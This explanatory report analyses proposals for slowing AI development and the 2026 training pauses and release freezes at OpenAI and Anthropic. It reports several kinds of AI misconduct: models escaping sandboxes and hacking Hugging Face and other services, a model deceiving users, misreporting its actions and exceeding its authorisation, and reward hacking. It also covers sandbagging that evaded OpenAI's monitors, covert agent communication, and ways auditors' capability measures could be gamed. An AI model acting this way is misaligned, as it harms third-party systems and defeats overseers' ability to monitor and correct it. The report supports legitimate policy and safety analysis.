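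Amodei wants to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period, but he still opposes stopping or pausing. He thinks either would be infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the speed limit Amodei recommends is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day waiting period, which it may extend, and postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

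The equation used for the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule gives a rough idea of the effect. τ is again the number of months a model would need to double its own research ability. The table shows how much of the unrestricted pace remains if AI does all the research and, without the limit, could use each improvement immediately.

| Waiting period | τ = 12 months | τ = 6 months | τ = 3 months |
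|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 96% | 93% | 87% |
| 60 days | 87% | 77% | 65% |
| 90 days | 82% | 70% | 57% |
| 9 months | 63% | 48% | 35% |

Anthropic's 14 days would therefore hardly slow a takeoff, while 90 days could slow a fast one considerably. Amodei argues that the shorter period at least prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. It also gives Anthropic's staff two weeks to find out whether to trust the model with that work.

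The fifth principle comes closer to limiting results. A Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), summarises it as requiring leading companies to limit what advanced models can do. thezvi writes that Anthropic prefers capability tests to perplexity but had not proposed a specific test.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* that society should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. If every developer has to do this, the more careful companies won't fall behind.

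The limit on how much smarter than people AI may become goes further than anything Pachocki or Amodei proposed, because it would apply even if alignment succeeded. Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, however well its goals match their own. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, Altman expects alignment and monitoring to limit progress in the near term, but thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He called this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

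The most important missing detail is a way to measure intelligence relative to people. Perplexity isn't enough by itself, since language models have long been better than people at guessing the next token and nobody takes that as proof of superintelligence. Tests of useful work are a better basis for comparison, but once models outperform the experts who write and grade them, those experts may not be able to tell how far ahead the models are.

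### Capability as a trigger

A regulator could also keep a limit on inputs but base its strictness on measured capability. The AI Futures Project would set its minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research this way. Auditors would test each company's models, including unreleased ones, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index could focus on risky abilities such as automating AI research, and would ideally include some private tests.

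Suppose the regulator wants models to gain no more than 6 points a year, and the auditors find that one company gained 3 points in a quarter, which is twice the permitted rate. If pace rises in direct proportion to research compute, the company can halve its pace by cutting research from 20% of its chips to 10%. If pace rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the share must fall to 5%. Nobody knows which is right, but the regulator could start with 10%, measure again after a quarter and cut further if necessary.

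The weakness of these limits is the delay between measurements. If models doubled their research ability every four months, that ability would grow by about two thirds between quarterly tests. The regulator would have to test more often as progress sped up, or set limits strict enough to allow for progress it hadn't yet measured.

Measured capability could also determine which models may work on AI research. A regulator could exclude every model above a certain index score from this work and raise the limit over time. The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could keep the limit constant only if it was fairly high. Otherwise, foreign developers could use better models for their research and would presumably overtake the country's companies.

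The Institute for Progress, a think tank, defines "pacing" as giving an AI developer reasons to move its resources elsewhere, but only once the developer crosses a threshold for risky automated research. Noah Smith, who published the Institute's analysis on his blog Noahpinion, uses the term more broadly, for any intentional slowing of AI development.

A speed limit could apply once AI conducts whole research projects without human direction. Anthropic rated none of its own work as fully autonomous in August 2026, so it could have continued at any speed under this rule. As with the age rule, people who doubt that AI will automate research have little reason to object. Once a company crosses the threshold, the effect depends on how strong the incentives are. Automated research might be so valuable by then that a company would rather accept the penalty. The same problem weakens a tax on research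 compute.

Governments may also recognise a threshold too late. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agrees AI has fully automated software engineering, companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones. This is one reason all its members would like to try moderate limits now.

### Making a model look weaker

If high benchmark scores bring restrictions, companies have a reason to want low ones. The most direct way to get them is sandbagging, which here means training a model to do worse on tests than it can. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks. A model that had learned to hide an ability should regain it much faster than a model could learn it from nothing. Auditors could also use AI systems to search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to sandbag.

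Log-perplexity is easy to raise as well. A developer could slightly lower the probability the model assigns to each correct token without changing which token it ranks first. The developer could also leave some program code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage that doesn't count. An auditor could catch both with access to the training code and the model's raw outputs, but not from the final score alone.

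It is harder to prevent a company from complying with the measure while improving abilities it leaves out. If the index contains mostly programming tests, researchers can improve their models' ability to choose experiments. Each model then scores only slightly higher on the index while becoming much more useful for AI research. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often would help, as would using several measures together. But the more measures a rule combines, the more the outcome depends on the weight given to each.

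Some models may also distort the results even if nobody at the company wants them to. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects models to get better at detecting when they are being tested or trained, and current alignment checks to become less reliable. A model that detected a test could behave better, or perform worse, than it would in real use. Perplexity is less likely to be distorted this way, because predicting a file doesn't look like a test of dangerous skills, but it doesn't measure how the model would use its skills.

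### A ceiling on monthly risk

Two companies with equally capable models may create very different amounts of danger if one monitors its model closely and the other hardly at all. A capability limit would restrict both equally. The fourth and most ambitious option from the AI Futures Project would limit the danger directly, with a rule such as "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month".

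The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them employee-level access to each company. Each assessor would estimate the probability that the company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. A weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company, would determine whether the company was under the ceiling. The assessors have to look ahead because nobody could correct the rule after a takeover.

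In the group's example, the assessors expect a takeoff to last 1.5 years at full speed, between the same two milestones as in Gan's model. They put the chance of a takeover at 75%, and think that the rule could lower it to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, 18 months contain 54 company-months. If every company has the same risk r in every month, and the risks are independent, then

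1 − (1 − r)^54 = 0.40, so r = 0.94%

or roughly 1% per company per month. The same formula gives 2.5% for the full-speed takeoff, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by more than half.

The calculation assumes the takeoff still lasts 18 months, but the companies would probably have to slow down to meet the ceiling. If the takeoff took 33 months, as it does in Gan's model when companies may use only 5% of their compute for capability research, a steady monthly risk of 1% per company would add up to a total risk of 63%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.5%. Adding companies also raises the total, and six companies at 1% would reach 66% in 18 months. A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total risk only if the regulator lowers it when the takeoff lengthens or more companies join.

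The ceiling can vary from month to month. The AI Futures Project expects less danger early in a takeoff and would set the ceiling above the average to allow for the later months. If each of the three companies kept its risk to 0.5% a month for the first nine months, each could take 1.4% a month for the next nine without raising the total risk above 40%.

Even 1% is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the outcome could include human extinction. The AI Futures Project admits this but thinks companies may find it extremely hard to get even that low. A company might need plans for a training run that yields a more capable model than expected, or for a model that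 tries to get unmonitored access to its data centre. The assessors would also have to believe the company would follow them.

The group still considers a well-run version of this the best option. Suppose a company catches a model trying to give its successor the model's own goals. A rule that slows research would help somewhat, but the company should withdraw the model and wait until it has a solution. A risk ceiling rewards it for doing so, and also for using safer designs that need ten times the compute, paying for better monitoring, or giving a named person the authority to switch off internal models. A company with a strong safety case could move faster, which would leave more time for the late stage that a constant compute share barely lengthens.

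The same flexibility makes the rule easy to abuse, because it depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. Assessors would also be slow to learn of their mistakes from experience. If the true risk were 3% per company per month instead of 1%, three companies would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting through a year without a takeover. Companies would spend that year citing the absence of a disaster as evidence that their models were safe. METR's existing assessments of AI companies don't include numerical risk estimates, so assessors have little practice to build on. The AI Futures Project fears that a poorly run system of this kind could displace cruder rules that are harder to game.

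Assessors would also need to agree on what they are estimating. If "takeover" means that a billion people have died, governments may have lost the power to intervene long before that. The group would prefer an earlier threshold, such as the point at which a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centres. But that definition is still vague, and an earlier threshold may be harder to agree on. A monthly ceiling also gives companies little reason to invest in alignment research that takes several years to pay off, and it may not account for the risk that another developer steals or copies the model. For these reasons, and because the ceiling takes more preparation, the group would introduce it only after simpler limits.

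A government could also abuse a risk ceiling. Officials could press the assessors to rate a company they disliked at 1.5% and a favoured one at 0.8%, and nobody could prove that the numbers were biased. A compute limit is harder to abuse because every company has to meet the same percentage, and if an official takes a bribe to overlook a violation, others can find the discrepancy in the records of chip use.

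## Withholding releases while research continues

In a deployment freeze, a developer withholds a finished or nearly finished model from the public while continuing its research. Unlike the limits described so far, a freeze doesn't restrict how the developer builds its models or which models its researchers may use. OpenAI voluntarily withheld models twice in 2026, and the US government forced Anthropic to withhold Claude Fable 5.

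### What a freeze leaves running

During a freeze, customers can't use the new model and the developer earns nothing from it. Criminals can't use it to attack computer systems unless they steal it. Rivals can't use it for research or train their own models on its answers (distillation).

Training, experiments and internal deployment continue during a release freeze. The developer may use thousands of copies of the withheld model to write code and grade its successor's work. If a takeoff comes from AI doing AI research, the freeze does not address the cause.

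The age rule does almost the reverse of a release delay, since it makes the developer's researchers wait rather than the public. If a takeoff were fast enough for a nine-month age rule to halve the pace of progress, a nine-month release delay would leave that pace unchanged.

The lost sales may hardly slow research, because most customers would keep paying for older models and investors could cover the lost revenue. A release freeze could even speed up research in the short run. In Gan's example, a developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 45% for customers. If the developer moved an idle third of the customers' share to research, research compute would rise by 30%. Progress would be about 14% faster if its pace rises with the square root of compute. A developer with more demand than its chips can serve, as Anthropic has had, would more likely sell the spare compute to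 other customers.

felipecalerof objects to taxes on all AI use partly because the danger from misalignment and catastrophic misuse comes mostly from more capable models, not from wider use. The same objection applies to deployment freezes. It is convincing for misalignment. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July was, as OpenAI told Nolan, an internal research prototype "never intended for public release". A ban on releases would not have affected it at all. For misuse the objection is weaker, since a terrorist can't get help from a model that only its developer can use.

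The opposite arrangement is to stop research and keep serving customers. The developer would keep its income and would not build a better model, but outsiders could still misuse its best finished model and rivals could still copy it. A rule that reserves all compute for customers would fully implement this arrangement. IFP's version of pacing would move some chips and staff from research to serving customers, while a deployment freeze pushes them toward research.

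### The gap between internal and public models

Developers always have better models than the public, but their lead is usually short (at least six weeks in the case of Mythos Preview). A freeze on releases lengthens this lead, and the faster AI improves, the more each additional month matters.

Let D be the number of months between a model's first internal use and its release, and let τ again be the number of months a model would need to double its own research ability. If AI does all the research without any delay, the developer's newest model is better at research than the newest public one by a factor of

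e^(D/τ)

The table compares a normal lag of six weeks with the same lag after a six-month freeze.

| τ | Gap with a six-week lag | Gap after a six-month freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 12 times |

Human researchers and scarce chips would slow this growth, so the real gaps would probably be smaller. But governments and voters judge AI largely by the models they can try. In the last row, during the fastest part of a takeoff, those models would be one twelfth as good at research as the one inside the company.

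IFP lists a growing gap of this kind as a risk of automated research. A company whose internal models were far ahead of everyone else's could gain great economic power, or a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative but points out that companies have often used such imbalances to cause widespread harm.

### Claude Fable 5: nineteen days offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic was therefore already withholding some of the model's abilities from most customers.

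Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order came in a letter at 5:21 pm that didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to aicentral's *Grounded*, by 9:59 pm requests to either model returned an error message directing users to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models kept running.

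Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the reason for the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the suspension prevented very little misuse, because anyone could get the same help from models still on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

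The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted more activity inside the company than most deployment freezes would. But it applied to people based on their nationality rather than how they used the model. As Anthropic described it, the order would not have stopped training or kept American staff from using Fable 5 to develop its successor.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, numbering over 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, 19 days after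 losing it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models so officials could test them before a broad release.

### GPT-6 Astra: released without its best cyber skills

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

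OpenAI delayed the release of Astra and paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Smaller-scale work then continued under tighter controls.

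Further tests convinced OpenAI that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one test in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and chained them into an attack. When the browser opened a prepared file, Astra's code escaped the isolation that normally contains web pages and ran commands on the computer itself.

OpenAI released Astra anyway on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, but held back its most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers got those first, and OpenAI planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. Astra refuses most requests for these functions from other users, and other safeguards have to catch the rest. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

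Apart from the cyber functions, the staged release was very short. 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* reports that Business and Pro customers began getting Astra a day after the launch and customers on the $20 plan had it a few hours later. That left outsiders almost no time to find problems before millions of people could use the model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra and similar models now have to go through an alignment evaluation, which can block internal use, before staff may use them. This may matter more for a takeoff than a release delay because it can stop staff from using a model for research, which a release delay does not do. OpenAI runs and judges the evaluation itself.

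### GPT-6.1 Astra: skipped

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, and in some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

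Part of the problem seems to have come from an improvement in the model's persistence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task got difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. A model that works harder to finish a task may also be more willing to bypass whatever is in its way.

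OpenAI shelved the release but reportedly kept the base model for further training. Much of the company's training had already stopped by then. On 20 September, another model had got round a network restriction during training, so OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models. Because the two measures overlapped, nobody outside can tell how much shelving the release slowed OpenAI by itself. It probably had little effect, since training could have continued without the other incident.

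The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for a new model, depending on the exact date planned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

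Customers also got a more capable model than GPT-6 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored 5.2% higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Withholding GPT-6.1 kept one unreliable model away from customers, but a model better suited to speeding up AI research followed within two months.

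### The case for freezing releases

A deployment freeze is easy to start. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in under five hours and restored it a day after the government lifted its controls. A cap on research compute requires meters and auditors before it can start. A developer that interrupts a large training run may lose some of its work.

Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was gone, while checking an age rule would require inspectors inside the company. However, outsiders can't see a freeze that begins before release. They can confirm that nobody is selling a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but they can't tell what its developer is doing with it.

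Limiting misuse is the strongest argument for withholding releases. If a model can write working attacks on well-protected systems, delaying its release gives software companies time to find and fix their flaws with it before criminals can use it. Releasing Astra to defenders first is meant to give them this head start while other customers use its remaining abilities. This approach depends on the model running on servers that the developer controls or can cut off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall every copy.

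A delay also gives people time for tests that they couldn't have designed earlier. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which it happened and added tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that customers' versions have tried this in 56% of the tests that imitated the original evaluation, while Astra never did. The result gave OpenAI some evidence on a specific danger before the release, but it doesn't show that the delay made Astra safer, because OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model.

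### Lost revenue and less evidence

A freeze hurts the developer immediately. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI's August pause might put it on a different release schedule from Anthropic's while both companies prepared to list their shares. Customers who need the best model can go to a rival. A society worried about misuse may find this loss worthwhile, but a freeze does almost nothing for one worried about a takeoff, because continued research keeps increasing capabilities. The main exception is that other developers, including Chinese ones, have one fewer model to learn from.

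A freeze also reduces what the public can learn about AI. OpenAI promised to publish the details of Astra's safety tests on launch day in the system card, a long report that developers usually release with a new model. Its summary that day disclosed that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on an evaluation, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. Anyone deciding whether AI is moving too fast would want to know this, and a developer has much less reason to publish it about a model it isn't selling.

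Outside tests matter because they can contradict the developer's. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint. OpenAI and the institute may have tested different situations, so both could be right. If OpenAI alone had been able to test the model, the public would have heard only its more favourable result.

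Governments can supply some of this evidence by testing a model before release, without exposing the public to it. Anthropic has promised early access for such tests, but only before a broad release, so the promise may not cover a research prototype that the company never intends to sell. IFP wants companies to publish information about how far they have automated their research. This could reveal the effects of an unreleased model, though customers and independent researchers still couldn't try it.

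felipecalerof points to another benefit of letting people use AI that isn't yet very dangerous. Institutions and the wider culture can find out what they can't cope with while the stakes are still low. If a developer releases only every third model, people have fewer such chances and face a larger jump each time.

A developer could avoid much of this by applying the freeze to itself, so that its researchers can't use a model until customers can. It would then have an incentive to finish testing quickly, and the delay would slow research too. OpenAI delayed Astra for 27 days after its announcement. If a company held every new model back from both researchers and customers for that long, the equation for the age rule gives 88% of the unrestricted pace at τ = 6 months and 79% at τ = 3 months.

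## Partial stops at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Besides holding back finished models, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026. They usually did so because a model had entered computer systems without permission. No government ordered these stops, and nearly everything known about them comes from the two companies.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided for each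 piece of work whether it could safely resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time, engineers hardened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and monitored more of the training. As OpenAI worded it, the pause did not cover prototypes never meant for release, although one of these had taken part in the breach. Other restrictions may have covered those prototypes.

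OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, though its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead, partly to collect evidence that the models were aligned and the new safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

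The hold on the large run lasted at least the ten days between those dates, and perhaps five or six weeks if it began soon after the breach. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run, so outsiders can't tell whether it was already under way when the hold began.

Work on Astra also had to meet the stricter security requirements that OpenAI had announced on 7 August. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the requirements probably slowed capability research more than safety research.

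OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company did not present any of this as slowing AI for its own sake, and its *Pacing our model development* says, "The point is not to stop progress".

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

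This stop came closer to a full halt than any other in 2026. It covered the training of the strongest models and much of their use inside the company, so it also limited how much they could help with AI research. The statement mentions only internal inference, so customers apparently kept their access. OpenAI's researchers could presumably also keep working with weaker models.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services. They escaped from sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted code), moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with each other despite the isolation. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened the network and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting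 them down. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, but this doesn't rule out routes that would take more effort.

These results suggest that OpenAI restarted its large run too early. It had spent weeks securing its research environments, judged on 28 August that they met the new requirements, and learned within a month that agents could still get out. The company contained the September incident, though, so some of the new protection may have worked.

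OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. No outside organisation is known to have approved the restart.

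### Anthropic's faulty training environments

Anthropic's interruptions started earlier in the year, though it did not describe most of them publicly until 31 August. The first was in February, during reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had begun to reward-hack, finding ways to earn high grades without doing the task. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" when nobody had mentioned one, and it padded its answers with disclaimers to score well on honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

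By spring, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. An environment consists of a task, the software around it and the program that grades it, and a model learns to exploit any fault in the grading. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the underlying software. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those environments before putting them back into use. Anthropic does not say that training stopped during this month.

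The company began a large security effort at about the same time. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort slowed research by taking away people instead of chips. If chips can easily replace researchers, as Whitfill and Wu's first estimate implies, the slowdown was modest.

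Anthropic's summer pauses followed incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It resumed the external tests after asking every partner to follow new rules. For example, partners must check that the sandbox is sealed before each test and have a monitor that can end a run if the model goes outside its permitted scope.

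Stopping these evaluations delays information about what new models can do, but it slows the developer only if a release or further training has to wait for the results. The other summer pause affected training directly. For several weeks, Anthropic suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models while it built a classifier to catch escape attempts. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier.

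*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the evaluation pause relatively minor and the training pause plausibly much more expensive, though apparently smaller than OpenAI's two-week stop. Anthropic did not say what share of its training stopped, so the comparison with OpenAI's stop is a guess.

There is some evidence that repairing environments makes models safer. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment used only faulty environments, so it probably exaggerates the harm from a mixture in which a tenth are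 faulty. The result still gives a developer a good reason to stop and repair faulty environments before training further.

### A pretraining run moved to January

Anthropic disclosed its longest delay first to investors, in the prospectus for its share listing, which was made public on 26 October. Among the risks, the company wrote that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. The headline of NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* is misleading, because Anthropic postponed one run rather than halting all its training.

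Amodei gave more detail on 30 November in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company could yet provide, so it moved the training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

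Anthropic is using the time partly to move staff. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security and monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others are following, including some senior technical leaders. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

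Smaller research continues. Amodei concedes in a footnote, reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), that this will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all. The growth rates used earlier give a rough idea of how much. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six weeks of research make them

3^(6/52) = 1.14

times as efficient. Effective compute normally grows 13.5-fold a year, so this gain is worth about two and a half weeks of ordinary progress. A run of the planned size that starts six weeks late would therefore put Anthropic about three and a half weeks behind. Transferring researchers to safety work makes the loss larger, while using the extra time to add chips to the run makes it smaller.

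### The stops compared

| What stopped | Trigger | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | Cheating and faulty tasks | Testing and repair of environments | About a month from April | New specification and review |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face breach | Other research, service to customers | Two weeks | Hardened environments, wider monitoring |
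| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber skills | Smaller training runs and evaluations | At least 10 days, until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A model reached the internet | Security tests; apparently service to customers | 11 days, until 1 October | Escape tests and repairs |
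| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Claude entered real systems during tests | Most other work | Over by 31 August | New rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Claude entered real systems during tests | Other reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some | New classifier or manual review |
| Anthropic: next pretraining run | Higher standards, no incident | Smaller research | At least six weeks, until January | Enough progress on security and alignment |

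In every case, the company chose the condition and decided when it had met that condition. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February, according to Axios. Its later stops therefore did not fulfil any such promise.

In most of the stops, the company was repairing a particular part of the system, and it ended the stop when it thought the repair was good enough. The stops were short because a company that finds a hole in a sandbox, for example, has no reason to keep waiting once it believes the hole is closed. A company's next stop depends on whether it finds another fault, so a regulator that wanted to slow the field could not count on a stop happening when a slowdown was most needed.

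The pretraining delay is different because Anthropic raised its standard before anything went wrong. It therefore comes closest to the principle that safeguards must improve before models become more capable, which Amodei wants written into law and Altman wants all developers to adopt.

### How much time the stops cost

Neither company has published an estimate of what it lost by partially stopping, whether in dollars, FLOP or capability. OpenAI wrote that the August security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and hurt its revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports from the same prospectus that a frontier run takes weeks or months and costs many millions of dollars, but that figure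 doesn't measure the cost of a delay.

The share price is also weak evidence of how much investors expected the delay to cost Anthropic. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, but an index provider added the company to its global indexes at the end of that day, so many funds had to buy the shares anyway.

OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days, or 7% of a year. If all progress had stopped on those days, OpenAI would have kept 93% of its usual pace over the year. Most research continued during the first pause, so the loss from them was probably smaller, but the longer holds on the largest run and on Astra add to OpenAI's total loss. Anthropic's six weeks are 12% of a year, but they affect one stage of development. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's compute limits would add 10 to 15 months to a takeoff in Gan's model.

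OpenAI's new monitoring may cost it more than the pause that introduced it. The company estimates that monitoring uses additional compute equal to about 20% of the inference it watches. Suppose that half of OpenAI's research compute goes to inference of this kind. The same chips then do 9% less research, because

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2) = 0.91

If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, this slows research by about 5%, a loss of 17 days of progress over a year. If the pace rises in direct proportion to compute, the loss is 33 days. The square-root assumption is arbitrary, but it shows how a small permanent burden can delay research more than a short stop.

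No published measure of capabilities shows a slowdown yet. The Epoch AI data that IFP cites end in August. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR did the work behind its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. This was after the April freeze and during or just after the summer pauses. OpenAI released the improved GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after resuming training.

Even complete stops this short would be hard to detect on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's models have gained 16 points on it since early 2025, or about 0.9 a month, so a two-week stop would reduce the gain by less than half a point and a six-week stop by about 1.3 points. A training delay also shows up in the index only once people can test the affected models, which for Anthropic's postponed run will be some time in 2027.

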